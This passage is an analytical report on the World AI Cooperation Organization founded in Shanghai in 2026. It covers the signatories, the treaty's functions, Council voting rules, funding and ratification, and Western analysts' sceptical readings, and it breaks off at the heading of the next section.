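# What Western analysts think the World AI Cooperation Organization is for

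## What was founded in Shanghai in July 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, most of them developing countries in Asia and Africa. The published list of signatories includes no G7 or European Union country.

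WAICO is independent and outside the UN system, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's report from the day after the signing. The UN Secretary-General did attend the signing. WAICO is also easily confused with the World AI Conference (WAIC), the yearly gathering of officials, companies and researchers in Shanghai where China first publicly proposed WAICO. The 2026 conference opened the day after the signing.

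### From proposal to signing

The idea comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, proposed in 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows standards policy in China, identifies two of those principles as the groundwork for WAICO. One is respect for national sovereignty in how countries deploy AI. The other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN framework to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. China then sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, meaning the training, equipment and advice that help a country use and regulate AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus.

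China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the opening of that year's World AI Conference, as Cao reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The proposal had little detail at that point. Even the choice of Shanghai as the seat was only under "preliminary consideration", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

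Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. He hoped the new body would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. APEC's 21 members include the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, but by the end of July 2026 six members had signed: China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei.

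Preparations became visible again in June 2026. On 11 June China and Zambia, joint founders of a "group of friends" on AI capacity building, held a meeting at UN headquarters to prepare for the UN's own talks on AI. On 17 June officials in Beijing told a press conference that they were speeding up work on WAICO, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented as a response to calls from the Global South. No government formally announced that it would join until the agreement was signed, according to the news agency report carried in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

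Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks of AI diplomacy that summer: the heads of leading AI companies joined G7 leaders at their summit in Évian, France, the UN gathered its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai.

Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the senior officials sent by other countries, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan; Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs; and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the Russian president's office. The next morning Xi told the conference that WAICO had "come into being", though the signatories had yet to ratify the agreement. *Xi tells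 World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the first time a Chinese president had addressed the conference in person.

### Who signed, and who didn't

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The regional grouping below follows SESEC, which puts Russia in Asia and Georgia in Europe.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
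|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
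| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Ministers represented Brunei and Togo in the second round of signing, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The other six countries signed through their embassies in Beijing, and Vietnam's representative was a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stands in for an ambassador.

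That makes 37 countries. At a briefing on 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that 38 had become founding members (Cao and Sun 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Guo did not name the extra country, and it remains unclear which one it is or when it signed. Growth slowed after July, with eight countries joining in the two weeks after the ceremony and, by China's count, one in the three months after that. Guo repeated that China would welcome more members.

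The absences go well beyond the G7 and the EU. India, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria and Mexico are all missing from the list of 37. So is Thailand, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the conference's opening ceremony. Many other countries also appear to have attended without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 "countries and international organizations" had official representatives at the conference. That figure combines governments and organisations, so it can't be used to calculate the share of attending governments that did not sign.

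SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks too high, since the 37 have roughly 3.3 billion people between them, which is closer to two-fifths. China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion of those. SESEC adds that most members have limited technological capabilities. Russia, Brazil and a few others have AI industries of some size, but none has one comparable to China's.

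Chinese officials describe the members, and the countries they still hope to attract, as the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Nobody keeps an official list. China considers itself part of the group, but Russia, Belarus and Serbia aren't usually included. Xi used the term twice in his speech to the conference without defining it, and most of the analysts in the later sections use it too.

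In December 2025, the United States had launched Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to take part. Pax Silica focuses on producing what AI runs on, while WAICO focuses on using the finished technology and agreeing rules for it.

### What China says WAICO is for

In the foreign ministry's summary of the agreement, WAICO exists to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Almost any government could sign up to that. SESEC's account of the work programme is more concrete and has three parts:

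- Capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries get a fair share of the benefits.
- A "supply-demand matching platform", which is meant to connect countries that want to apply AI with those that can provide it, to strengthen industrial cooperation and to encourage jointly built open-source software.
- Support for the UN, including its Global Digital Compact (the 2024 agreement among member states on digital cooperation) and its Sustainable Development Goals.

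The second item is important to the arguments that follow because a matching platform could work very differently if one member has most of the supply.

The emphasis has also shifted. At APEC in 2025, Xi talked about strategies, rules and standards. When Guo described the next steps in November 2026, he focused on "practical cooperation" and capacity building for the Global South, and mentioned rules only as a general hope for a fairer system of global AI governance. This may not mean much, as the two briefings had different audiences. But WAICO has had both purposes from the start, and readers who see it as a rule-making body will judge it by different standards than those who see it as an aid programme.

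*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents WAICO as the first of its kind. Whether it is the first depends partly on what counts as such an organization. SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has brought governments together since 2020. That partnership works within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and has no founding treaty.

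### Xi's pledges

Xi (2026), in *Full text*, the published transcript of the 17 July speech, made three specific promises for the next five years:

- China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes.
- China will develop AI "application cooperation centers" with six groupings of countries: the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and the regional blocs for Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and for Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC).
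- China will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI-based system for weather warnings.

The training pledge amounts to a modest 1,000 places a year across the developing world. Xi did not say how long a course would last or what it would teach, so a place might mean a week of seminars or a year of study. The weather system is the easiest of the three to check later, because one can count the countries that use it.

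Xi made all three promises in China's name. He did not say that WAICO would help deliver them or that they were limited to its members, though they come directly after the passage on WAICO in the transcript and it's natural to read them as its first programme. The centres are to be joint ventures with other organisations, several of which include countries that stayed out of WAICO, such as India, which belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

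In the speech, Xi also called for countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and said that AI's development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo. Stanciuc takes this as criticism of US policy, particularly the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Xi didn't name the United States, but he was probably referring to it.

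Xi also urged governments to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In AI, this mostly means open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because the developer has released their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in a local language could adapt an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and keep patient data in the country, provided it has the hardware and staff. If it used a closed model instead, it would have to send its requests to the developer's service, and the developer could change the price or cut off access. Strictly, "open source" also requires releasing things like the code and information about the training data, but politicians tend to use the terms interchangeably. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their models with open weights.

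### What Guterres said

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, watched the signing on 16 July and spoke at the conference the next day. His presence was valuable to China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) that Wang welcomed him to both events.

In *Secretary-General*, the UN's transcript of his remarks, Guterres (2026) praised the 2023 initiative as a strong sign of Chinese commitment and leadership, called WAICO "its natural development", and described China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success". He said nothing else about WAICO itself and did not ask anyone to join it.

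Most of Guterres's speech was about the UN's own projects. He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's report quotes him only up to this point. He immediately went on to identify that table as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN had held in Geneva earlier that month. He also asked for full support for a planned Global Fund for AI and a network of UN capacity-building centres, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated candidates. Both would serve much the same countries as WAICO. He also said that human rights must be protected, a subject Xi did not mention in his speech.

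The official Chinese account suggests closer agreement between Guterres and Xi than the UN transcript does. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, groups Guterres with the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, and reports that the four "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". Guterres did share Xi's general themes of inclusion and help for developing countries, but in the UN transcript he does not mention the training places, the regional centres or the weather system. He seems to have welcomed WAICO warmly as one contribution among several, while keeping the central role for the UN.

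### How outsiders have read it

"Western analysts" below means commentators, whatever their nationality, who write for Western institutions or who attribute a view of WAICO to the West. They don't share a single view. One view is that WAICO is largely a show to make China look like a leader in governing AI. Another is that it can influence how countries use AI even without formal authority to bind them. A more commercial view is that it helps Chinese models reach new markets. Others see it mainly as a repackaging of aid and partnerships that China already offered. Semafor, a US news outlet, compares China's bid for trust on AI with its conduct in the South China Sea, which gives some of its neighbours reason to doubt it.

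## What the founding treaty allows WAICO to do

WAICO's founding agreement gives the organisation a long list of tasks but very little power over its members. The members sit on a Council that can admit countries, set their contributions and create working groups. It appears to have no power to inspect companies, punish members for ignoring its advice or order governments to change their AI laws. The agreement probably isn't in force yet, because it needs three ratifications and China was the only country known to have ratified it by 9 November 2026.

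The treaty's text became public after the signing ceremony. Two days after the signing, András Hárs, a Hungarian lecturer in international law, wrote in Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026) that governments had seen the agreement but the public had not, so outsiders knew little about WAICO's structure, budget or admission rules. By 7 August, SESEC had linked to a copy. Later that month, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, published an analysis of the main articles. SESEC's shorter summary and the one from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs agree with his analysis where they overlap. Neither describes the voting rule, the funding clause or the ratification threshold, so those details depend on Magliveras's reading.

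### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to everyone, to expand international cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal jointly with AI's risks while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems. Magliveras's list of these purposes doesn't include human rights. Hárs had already noticed that the public statements about WAICO left them out, unless "safe use of AI" is read very broadly.

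Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI, which puts autonomous weapons and battlefield software outside its work. The limit presumably applies to WAICO's own projects and not to what members do afterwards, so a country could train engineers through WAICO and later employ them in its army. The same article lists six functions:

- build a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity building;
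- align and coordinate AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice;
- strengthen scientific cooperation and encourage joint work on open-source software;
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN process;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

A government can take part in this without giving up control of its own law. On technical standards, for example, WAICO could bring the members' standards agencies together, help them agree on a common test of how well a model answers medical questions, and recommend it. Each government would then decide whether to require the test. A treaty meant to bind members' AI policy would normally contain duties, such as adopting a given standard by a given date, and some way of dealing with members that don't comply. Hárs called WAICO the first international organisation created to regulate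 AI, but he was writing before the text was public, and Article 3 as Magliveras reports it doesn't really support that description.

Summaries of the agreement differ over which functions matter most. The three priorities SESEC lists include training and matchmaking but leave out aligning rules and standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, gives the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. Both are fair selections from Article 3. But "harmonising" is stronger than the wording Magliveras gives, because countries can coordinate their standards and still keep different ones.

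### How the Council votes

Article 5 creates only two organs, the Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions and, according to SESEC, the Secretariat carries them out. The Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. At its yearly plenary session, it elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no details of the chairperson's powers and expects the Council's rules of procedure to define them.

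Neither Magliveras nor SESEC explains how WAICO will choose the head of the Secretariat. That choice may matter more for day-to-day influence, because the staff will presumably work in Shanghai all year, while the full Council may meet only once a year.

Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must attend before the Council can decide anything. The Council first seeks consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that no member formally objects. If it can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. In the UN General Assembly, a country that abstains counts as present but not as voting. The figures below assume that WAICO will follow that convention and that each member has one vote.

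With 29 members, the number that signed at the ceremony, two-thirds is 19.3, so 20 have to attend. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. The same steps give the other rows.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes against that block a proposal if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
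| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras writes that 13 votes would carry a decision in a WAICO of 29. With 20 members present, that is the correct threshold only if one abstains, since a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of 19 is 12.7. His claim that "any 13 members" could carry a decision holds only when attendance is low, because a proposal would need 20 votes if all 29 members voted.

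Magliveras makes a similar slip in his most striking example, a WAICO with three members. The quorum would be two, and he argues that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. But two-thirds of two is 1.3, so if both members vote, both must vote yes. One vote is enough only if the other member abstains, and a member that dislikes a proposal can vote against it. The correction doesn't remove his underlying worry that an organisation this small would amount to a bilateral arrangement, since two countries could still hold a meeting and take decisions.

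These rules give China no veto. In a vote of all 38 members, it would need 25 others on its side to pass a contested proposal and 12 others to block one. Even if WAICO had only three members, the other two could outvote China if everyone attended. The effort to reach consensus before a vote gives China more leverage, but it gives the same leverage to small members such as Lesotho and Dominica. Magliveras mentions no rule on who decides that the Council has exhausted every effort, so a determined minority might be able to delay a vote for a long time.

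Low attendance is the bigger weakness. If only 26 of the 38 members came, 18, fewer than half the membership, could decide for the whole organisation. WAICO has many small, poor members, which will probably find it hardest to send officials to Shanghai for every session.

### Who pays

Equal votes offer limited protection to an organisation that depends on one country for its money. Article 9 allows three kinds of income. Members pay annual contributions, and WAICO can accept money from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other bodies. It can also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services, including to countries that haven't joined.

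The Council will agree a scale for annual contributions based on countries' contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Under an older version of the UPU's *Constitution*, members share the union's expenses, and each member's class determines its share. Magliveras counts ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed members. Like WAICO, the UPU also gets money from service charges and voluntary payments, but Magliveras still can't see why the drafters chose this model.

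One possible reason is that it limits how much the budget depends on China. China produces roughly two-thirds of the combined GDP of the 37 listed signatories, so if contributions followed national income, China would pay for most of WAICO. Under a class system, even the largest economy pays no more than the top rate. If, for illustration, China paid 50 shares and the other 37 members paid an average of four each, China would cover 50 of 198 shares, or about a quarter. Using the UPU's classes also saves WAICO from negotiating a new ranking, since almost every country already belongs to the UPU. But the Council may also take members' level of development and ability to pay into account, which could raise China's portion again.

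Outside money could make WAICO either more or less dependent on China. A grant from a foundation or development bank elsewhere would give it income that China doesn't control. A large gift from a Chinese technology company would make it more dependent, though the official scale of contributions would look as balanced as before. Article 9 requires the Council to approve such money, which may not restrict, distort or alter WAICO's purposes or functions. That should prevent donors from attaching the most blatant conditions. It probably wouldn't stop a company from paying for courses that teach officials to use its own models, because training and wider access are among WAICO's purposes.

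It is also unclear which governments can give extra money. Magliveras presumes the clause refers to governments outside WAICO. If he is wrong, China could add any amount to its regular contribution, subject to the Council's approval. Either way, China can pay for programmes directly, as it presumably will for the training places Xi pledged in China's name, and the Council would then have no obvious control over the spending.

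### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and lists no criteria, but the Council must approve each application, so existing members could turn an applicant down. Developing Telecoms, a trade publication, describes this as open participation without conditions based on values or systems of governance. The OECD's AI principles, which SESEC treats as the basis of the rival Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, include respect for human rights and democratic values. A government that objects to those terms can apply to WAICO without accepting anything comparable.

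Leaving WAICO is fairly easy. Under Article 17, a member gives written notice and names a withdrawal date at least a year ahead. It must still meet the obligations it has already taken on, including unpaid contributions. Magliveras thinks some members may seriously consider leaving if ratifications and new memberships don't grow substantially. The easy exit also gives governments that are unsure about WAICO a reason to try it.

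### Ratification

Signing an agreement usually shows that a government intends to join, and the state consents to be bound later, by ratifying it. Under Article 15, the WAICO agreement enters into force after only three ratifications.

China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had taken the lead in ratifying and that this showed its commitment to setting up the organisation, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). He spoke of WAICO's operations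 as something still to be achieved.

On 9 November, the WAICO agreement was still two ratifications short of entering into force. There is no sign of another ratification between then and early December, so it is very probably not in force, though a vote in a small country's parliament could easily have gone unreported.

Until the treaty enters into force, its founding members have few obligations. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed an agreement subject to ratification should avoid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose, unless it makes clear that it won't join. The signatories don't yet owe contributions, and no Council exists yet to make decisions.

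Magliveras assumes that the organisers hope all the signatories will ratify at nearly the same time, and he sees the low threshold as a way to guarantee an early start. But the first few countries to ratify could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before most signatories have a vote. Countries that join later would need consensus or a two-thirds majority to change those rules. China will be among the early members and would have a large say in the first decisions. However, it also has a good reason to wait for more ratifications, since hosting a world organisation with only three members would be embarrassing.

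### Binding rules and the gap left by the UN

Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO will later produce "hard law", meaning rules that states are legally obliged to follow. He suggests that these could be binding principles and guidelines, with no need for another treaty. This goes beyond what the treaty grants, and he doesn't cite an article that gives the Council this power.

An international organisation generally has the powers its members gave it, plus those it needs to carry out its tasks. Coordinating standards doesn't obviously require the power to impose them. Council decisions on contributions or admissions would presumably bind the members, because the agreement assigns those matters to the Council. A two-thirds vote on how to label AI-generated video probably wouldn't bind them unless they separately agreed that it would. If the Council tried to impose such a standard, member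 governments would have grounds to object, because the organisation is committed to respecting national sovereignty.

Magliveras is interested in the idea because he thinks the UN has achieved little on AI regulation. He lists its General Assembly resolutions on AI and sustainable development, the Global Digital Compact, and the 2025 resolution that set the terms for a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He argues that none of these can lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty that would. He believes that AI, which private companies mostly develop, needs global rules, and that writing them should have been the UN's job. He sees WAICO as a newcomer trying to "usurp" a role that the UN left open.

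Magliveras doesn't think WAICO's promoters are much concerned with Western countries. He thinks they are aiming at Asia and Africa, whose governments have dominated debate in the UN General Assembly for decades, and possibly at Latin America. The list of signatories fits this well. His explanation for the West's absence is less convincing. He expects some governments never to join because they already have mandatory AI rules, and gives the EU as an example. But Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws in late 2025 and signed anyway, and none of the functions in Article 3 would require a member to repeal its own laws. Political reasons may matter more in keeping the EU out.

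Magliveras argues that the UN falls short because it can't produce binding rules, but WAICO has no clear power to produce them either. Article 3 also gives it the task of promoting convergence with the UN process, which is an odd task for a body meant to take the UN's place. Binding international rules on AI have been slow to arrive elsewhere. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, concluded a convention on AI in 2024, and by Magliveras's count fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

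## The view that WAICO is largely a show

The case for dismissing WAICO as a stage for Chinese diplomacy is that it can't bind its members and its treaty probably isn't in force, but named analysts who dismiss it outright are hard to find. In *Waico and China's AI diplomacy*, an opinion piece for Singapore's Business Times, Eddie Milev (2026) describes this view as a temptation for "the West" without naming anyone who holds it. He doesn't share it, because he thinks WAICO can shape how countries use AI without having authority over them.

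### Who calls it a show

The closest thing to a direct statement of this view comes from a private Brookings discussion of the summer's AI summits, held on 23 July 2026, a week after the signing. Speakers were kept anonymous. According to Brookings' summary, they noted the lack of Western participants in WAICO and the small number of African ones, and described it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Someone also suggested that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

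It isn't clear how many people in the room agreed. They also met before the treaty's text was widely available, so they were probably judging the commitments from official statements. The remark about Africa needs some qualification, because 10 of the first 29 signatories were African, which is "few" only compared with the continent's 54 states. The speakers weren't simply hostile to China, since several also asked what Pax Silica, the US-led group, had to offer without a public framework or roadmap.

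Two experts come fairly close to this view in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, judges China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now. He also thinks dismissing it would be harmful, and he wants Europe to watch which states follow Serbia into WAICO. Georgia, another applicant to join the EU, had signed four days before the collection came out.

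The other expert, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as an umbrella for projects that China already ran with individual countries. She points out that little is known about its funding or specific initiatives, and that this vagueness is typical of China's recent initiatives. She doubts whether concrete projects will follow, but she does not suggest that nobody intends them to.

Other Western commentators take WAICO more seriously. Magliveras (2026) writes that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat", and SESEC thinks WAICO deserves global attention partly because of its scale. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China's AI strength is growing as America stunts our own* presents WAICO as a project with "unfriendly countries" and a sign of China's determination to outcompete the United States.

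### How governments have reacted

US officials have treated WAICO as a rival. A draft State Department letter warns countries that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, which cites a Reuters report of 14 August. The intended recipients had signed a US statement on AI cooperation in June. The draft doesn't mention China or WAICO. But in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, an unnamed US official made the target clear by questioning how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to promote a competing vision.

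Officials who thought WAICO was empty would have little reason to threaten its members with exclusion from something else. But the draft letter is weak evidence of settled US policy. It had no date, the State Department refused to comment on leaked documents, and officials still hadn't sent the letter when The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* appeared later in August. The draft also doesn't show that WAICO has achieved anything, because the officials may just dislike what membership signals.

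Kazakhstan caused the alarm. It joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. By late October it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on chips from the US company Nvidia. On 2 October, two and a half months after the Shanghai ceremony, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and its partners signed an initial agreement for a data centre with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. WAICO membership evidently hasn't stopped Kazakhstan from doing business with American suppliers. This supports the sceptics because it suggests that signing commits a government to very little.

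A month before the WAICO signing, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the Trump administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any framework for AI. The US would presumably have stayed out of a much stronger organisation as well, so its absence is not a verdict on WAICO's quality.

Europe's absence is a little more informative. Brookings reports that the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands all joined Pax Silica, the American group, at its June summit, so they weren't avoiding international AI groups in general. This shows that they preferred the US to China as a partner, but not whether they stayed out of WAICO because it looked pointless or because it looked like a threat.

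### The case for the sceptics

The missing members matter most if WAICO is meant to govern AI worldwide. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose findings Brookings summarises, estimates that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The remaining tenth is spread across all other countries, and much of it is presumably in places that haven't joined WAICO, such as the EU, Japan and the Gulf monarchies. If a company in California trained a dangerous model, no government on WAICO's Council would have authority over the company. The Council has no clear power over Chinese developers either.

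This is a serious weakness in a rule-making body, but it matters much less for an organisation that trains officials and matches countries with suppliers. A health ministry in Zambia can learn to use an AI system without the G7 taking part. Governments also want this kind of help. Before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the talks should cover. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's focus on capacity building may therefore appeal to some governments but make its programme seem thin to experts who care mainly about safety.

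Sceptics can also point out that WAICO has published little about its money and work. The treaty explains how the Council will set contributions, but no total budget or list of funded projects appears to be public. The most specific plans, such as Xi's training places and weather system, belong to China. At the July conference, China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, from computing to security, but it is a national plan rather than a WAICO work programme.

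In August, SESEC described WAICO as still finalising its leadership and governance. The Next Web wrote in the same month that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai, but this was probably at most a preparatory office, since China was still setting up the organisation in November.

The missing detail is weaker evidence that WAICO is largely a show than it seems, because there is no Council yet to adopt a budget. At this stage, WAICO would look much the same whether or not it had serious plans. The evidence would be stronger if it still had no budget or projects a year after its Council first met.

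### Schaefer's doubt

Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, makes a more careful version of the sceptical argument in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the July conference. She sees WAICO as China's bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She also thinks China means it to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology.

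Schaefer thinks Xi is betting that an alternative based in Shanghai will appeal to those countries, because they can't afford the most advanced American models and are wary of following rules made in institutions they didn't build. She notes that China's earlier attempts to establish technology governance organisations haven't been particularly successful, but she finds this offer "more attractive than most". She won't be convinced that it has real traction until a broader range of countries signs on.

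Schaefer doubts whether WAICO will succeed, but she doesn't suggest that China is only pretending to try. If WAICO were purely for display, more signatures would only add to the display, and there would be no point in waiting for them.

The bet she describes has some support. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, expects policymakers in Washington to dismiss Xi's language about respecting other cultures, but says they aren't the audience. She thinks China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion probably matters more in places without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. Costigan also sees obstacles, including China's increasingly strained claim to be a developing country itself. Even some of Washington's partners are nervous about relying on American supply. Participants at the Brookings meeting said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance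 about access to advanced US models after the US government held up Anthropic's Fable 5.

Schaefer seems to have written before the second round of signing, so the signatures since July bear on whether her condition has been met. Membership has since grown by nearly a third. The eight publicly named newcomers have a combined population of roughly 330 million, about a tenth of the total for all 37 listed members. Vietnam is a substantial manufacturing economy, and Georgia makes the list slightly more varied.

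The range of countries has hardly changed, though. None of the eight has a leading AI industry or belongs to the G7 or the EU. Growth has also stalled. The Next Web, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that WAICO had reached 38 members within about a month of its founding, and China's count was still 38 in November.

Schaefer doesn't name the countries that would change her mind, so this is arguable, but the condition hasn't been met on any ordinary reading of "broader". A signature from Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or Singapore would matter more than several more from small states. But Kazakhstan's example suggests that signatures are a weak measure of traction. Ratifications would be a better one, and China's is still the only one known.

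### The record of earlier Chinese-led bodies

Schaefer doesn't name the organisations behind her remark about China's record. The most similar recent organisation to WAICO is the World Data Organization, which launched in March 2026 with a promise from Xi to help build agreement on rules for data, according to The Star's *Chinese President Xi welcomes World Data Organization* (2026). Its founding members include a company, Malaysia's Zetrix AI, so unlike WAICO it isn't an organisation of governments. It was also less than four months old when WAICO's founders signed their treaty, too young to have much of a record.

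The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong doesn't deal with technology, but it is a closer comparison for how a Chinese-led treaty body gets started. Mediators help the parties to a dispute reach their own settlement and, unlike judges, can't impose one. CRI's *China welcomes more countries to join IOMed* (2025), from China's state radio broadcaster, describes where IOMed stood on 21 October 2025, 144 days after the signing. WAICO was nearly the same age in early December 2026.

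| | IOMed, 21 October 2025 | WAICO, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | 30 May 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Signatories | 37 | 38 (November count) |
| Known ratifications | 8 | 1 |
| Treaty in force | Yes, since August 2025 | Very probably not |
| Operating | Yes | No sign of it |

China can clearly have an organisation running less than five months after its signing ceremony. This counts against the idea that its new institutions never get past the announcement, but it also makes WAICO look slow. China ratified the IOMed convention soon after signing it, but took almost four months to ratify the WAICO agreement. It isn't clear why. The other signatories have been slower too, which could mean they are less enthusiastic about WAICO or just that AI ministries and parliaments need longer to consider the agreement.

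Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, presented IOMed's quick start as proof of international support. A better test of a mediation body is whether governments bring it their disputes, and the first few months were hardly long enough to show that. According to IOMed, China declared when it ratified that it would not submit its World Trade Organization disputes. This may only have been to avoid duplicating the WTO's own procedures, but it shows that China can host and promote an organisation while keeping an important category of its own business out of it. China could do the same with WAICO, for instance by keeping decisions about which Chinese models foreigners may use away from the Council.

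IOMed's experience can't show how much countries will use WAICO. Mediation requires two governments in a dispute to both accept help, whereas a country can take a training course or adopt a weather system without an opponent's consent. The two organisations attracted almost the same number of signatories, which might mean that a fairly fixed group of governments signs whatever China proposes, but confirming this would require comparing the two lists.

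## The view that WAICO can shape AI use without formal authority

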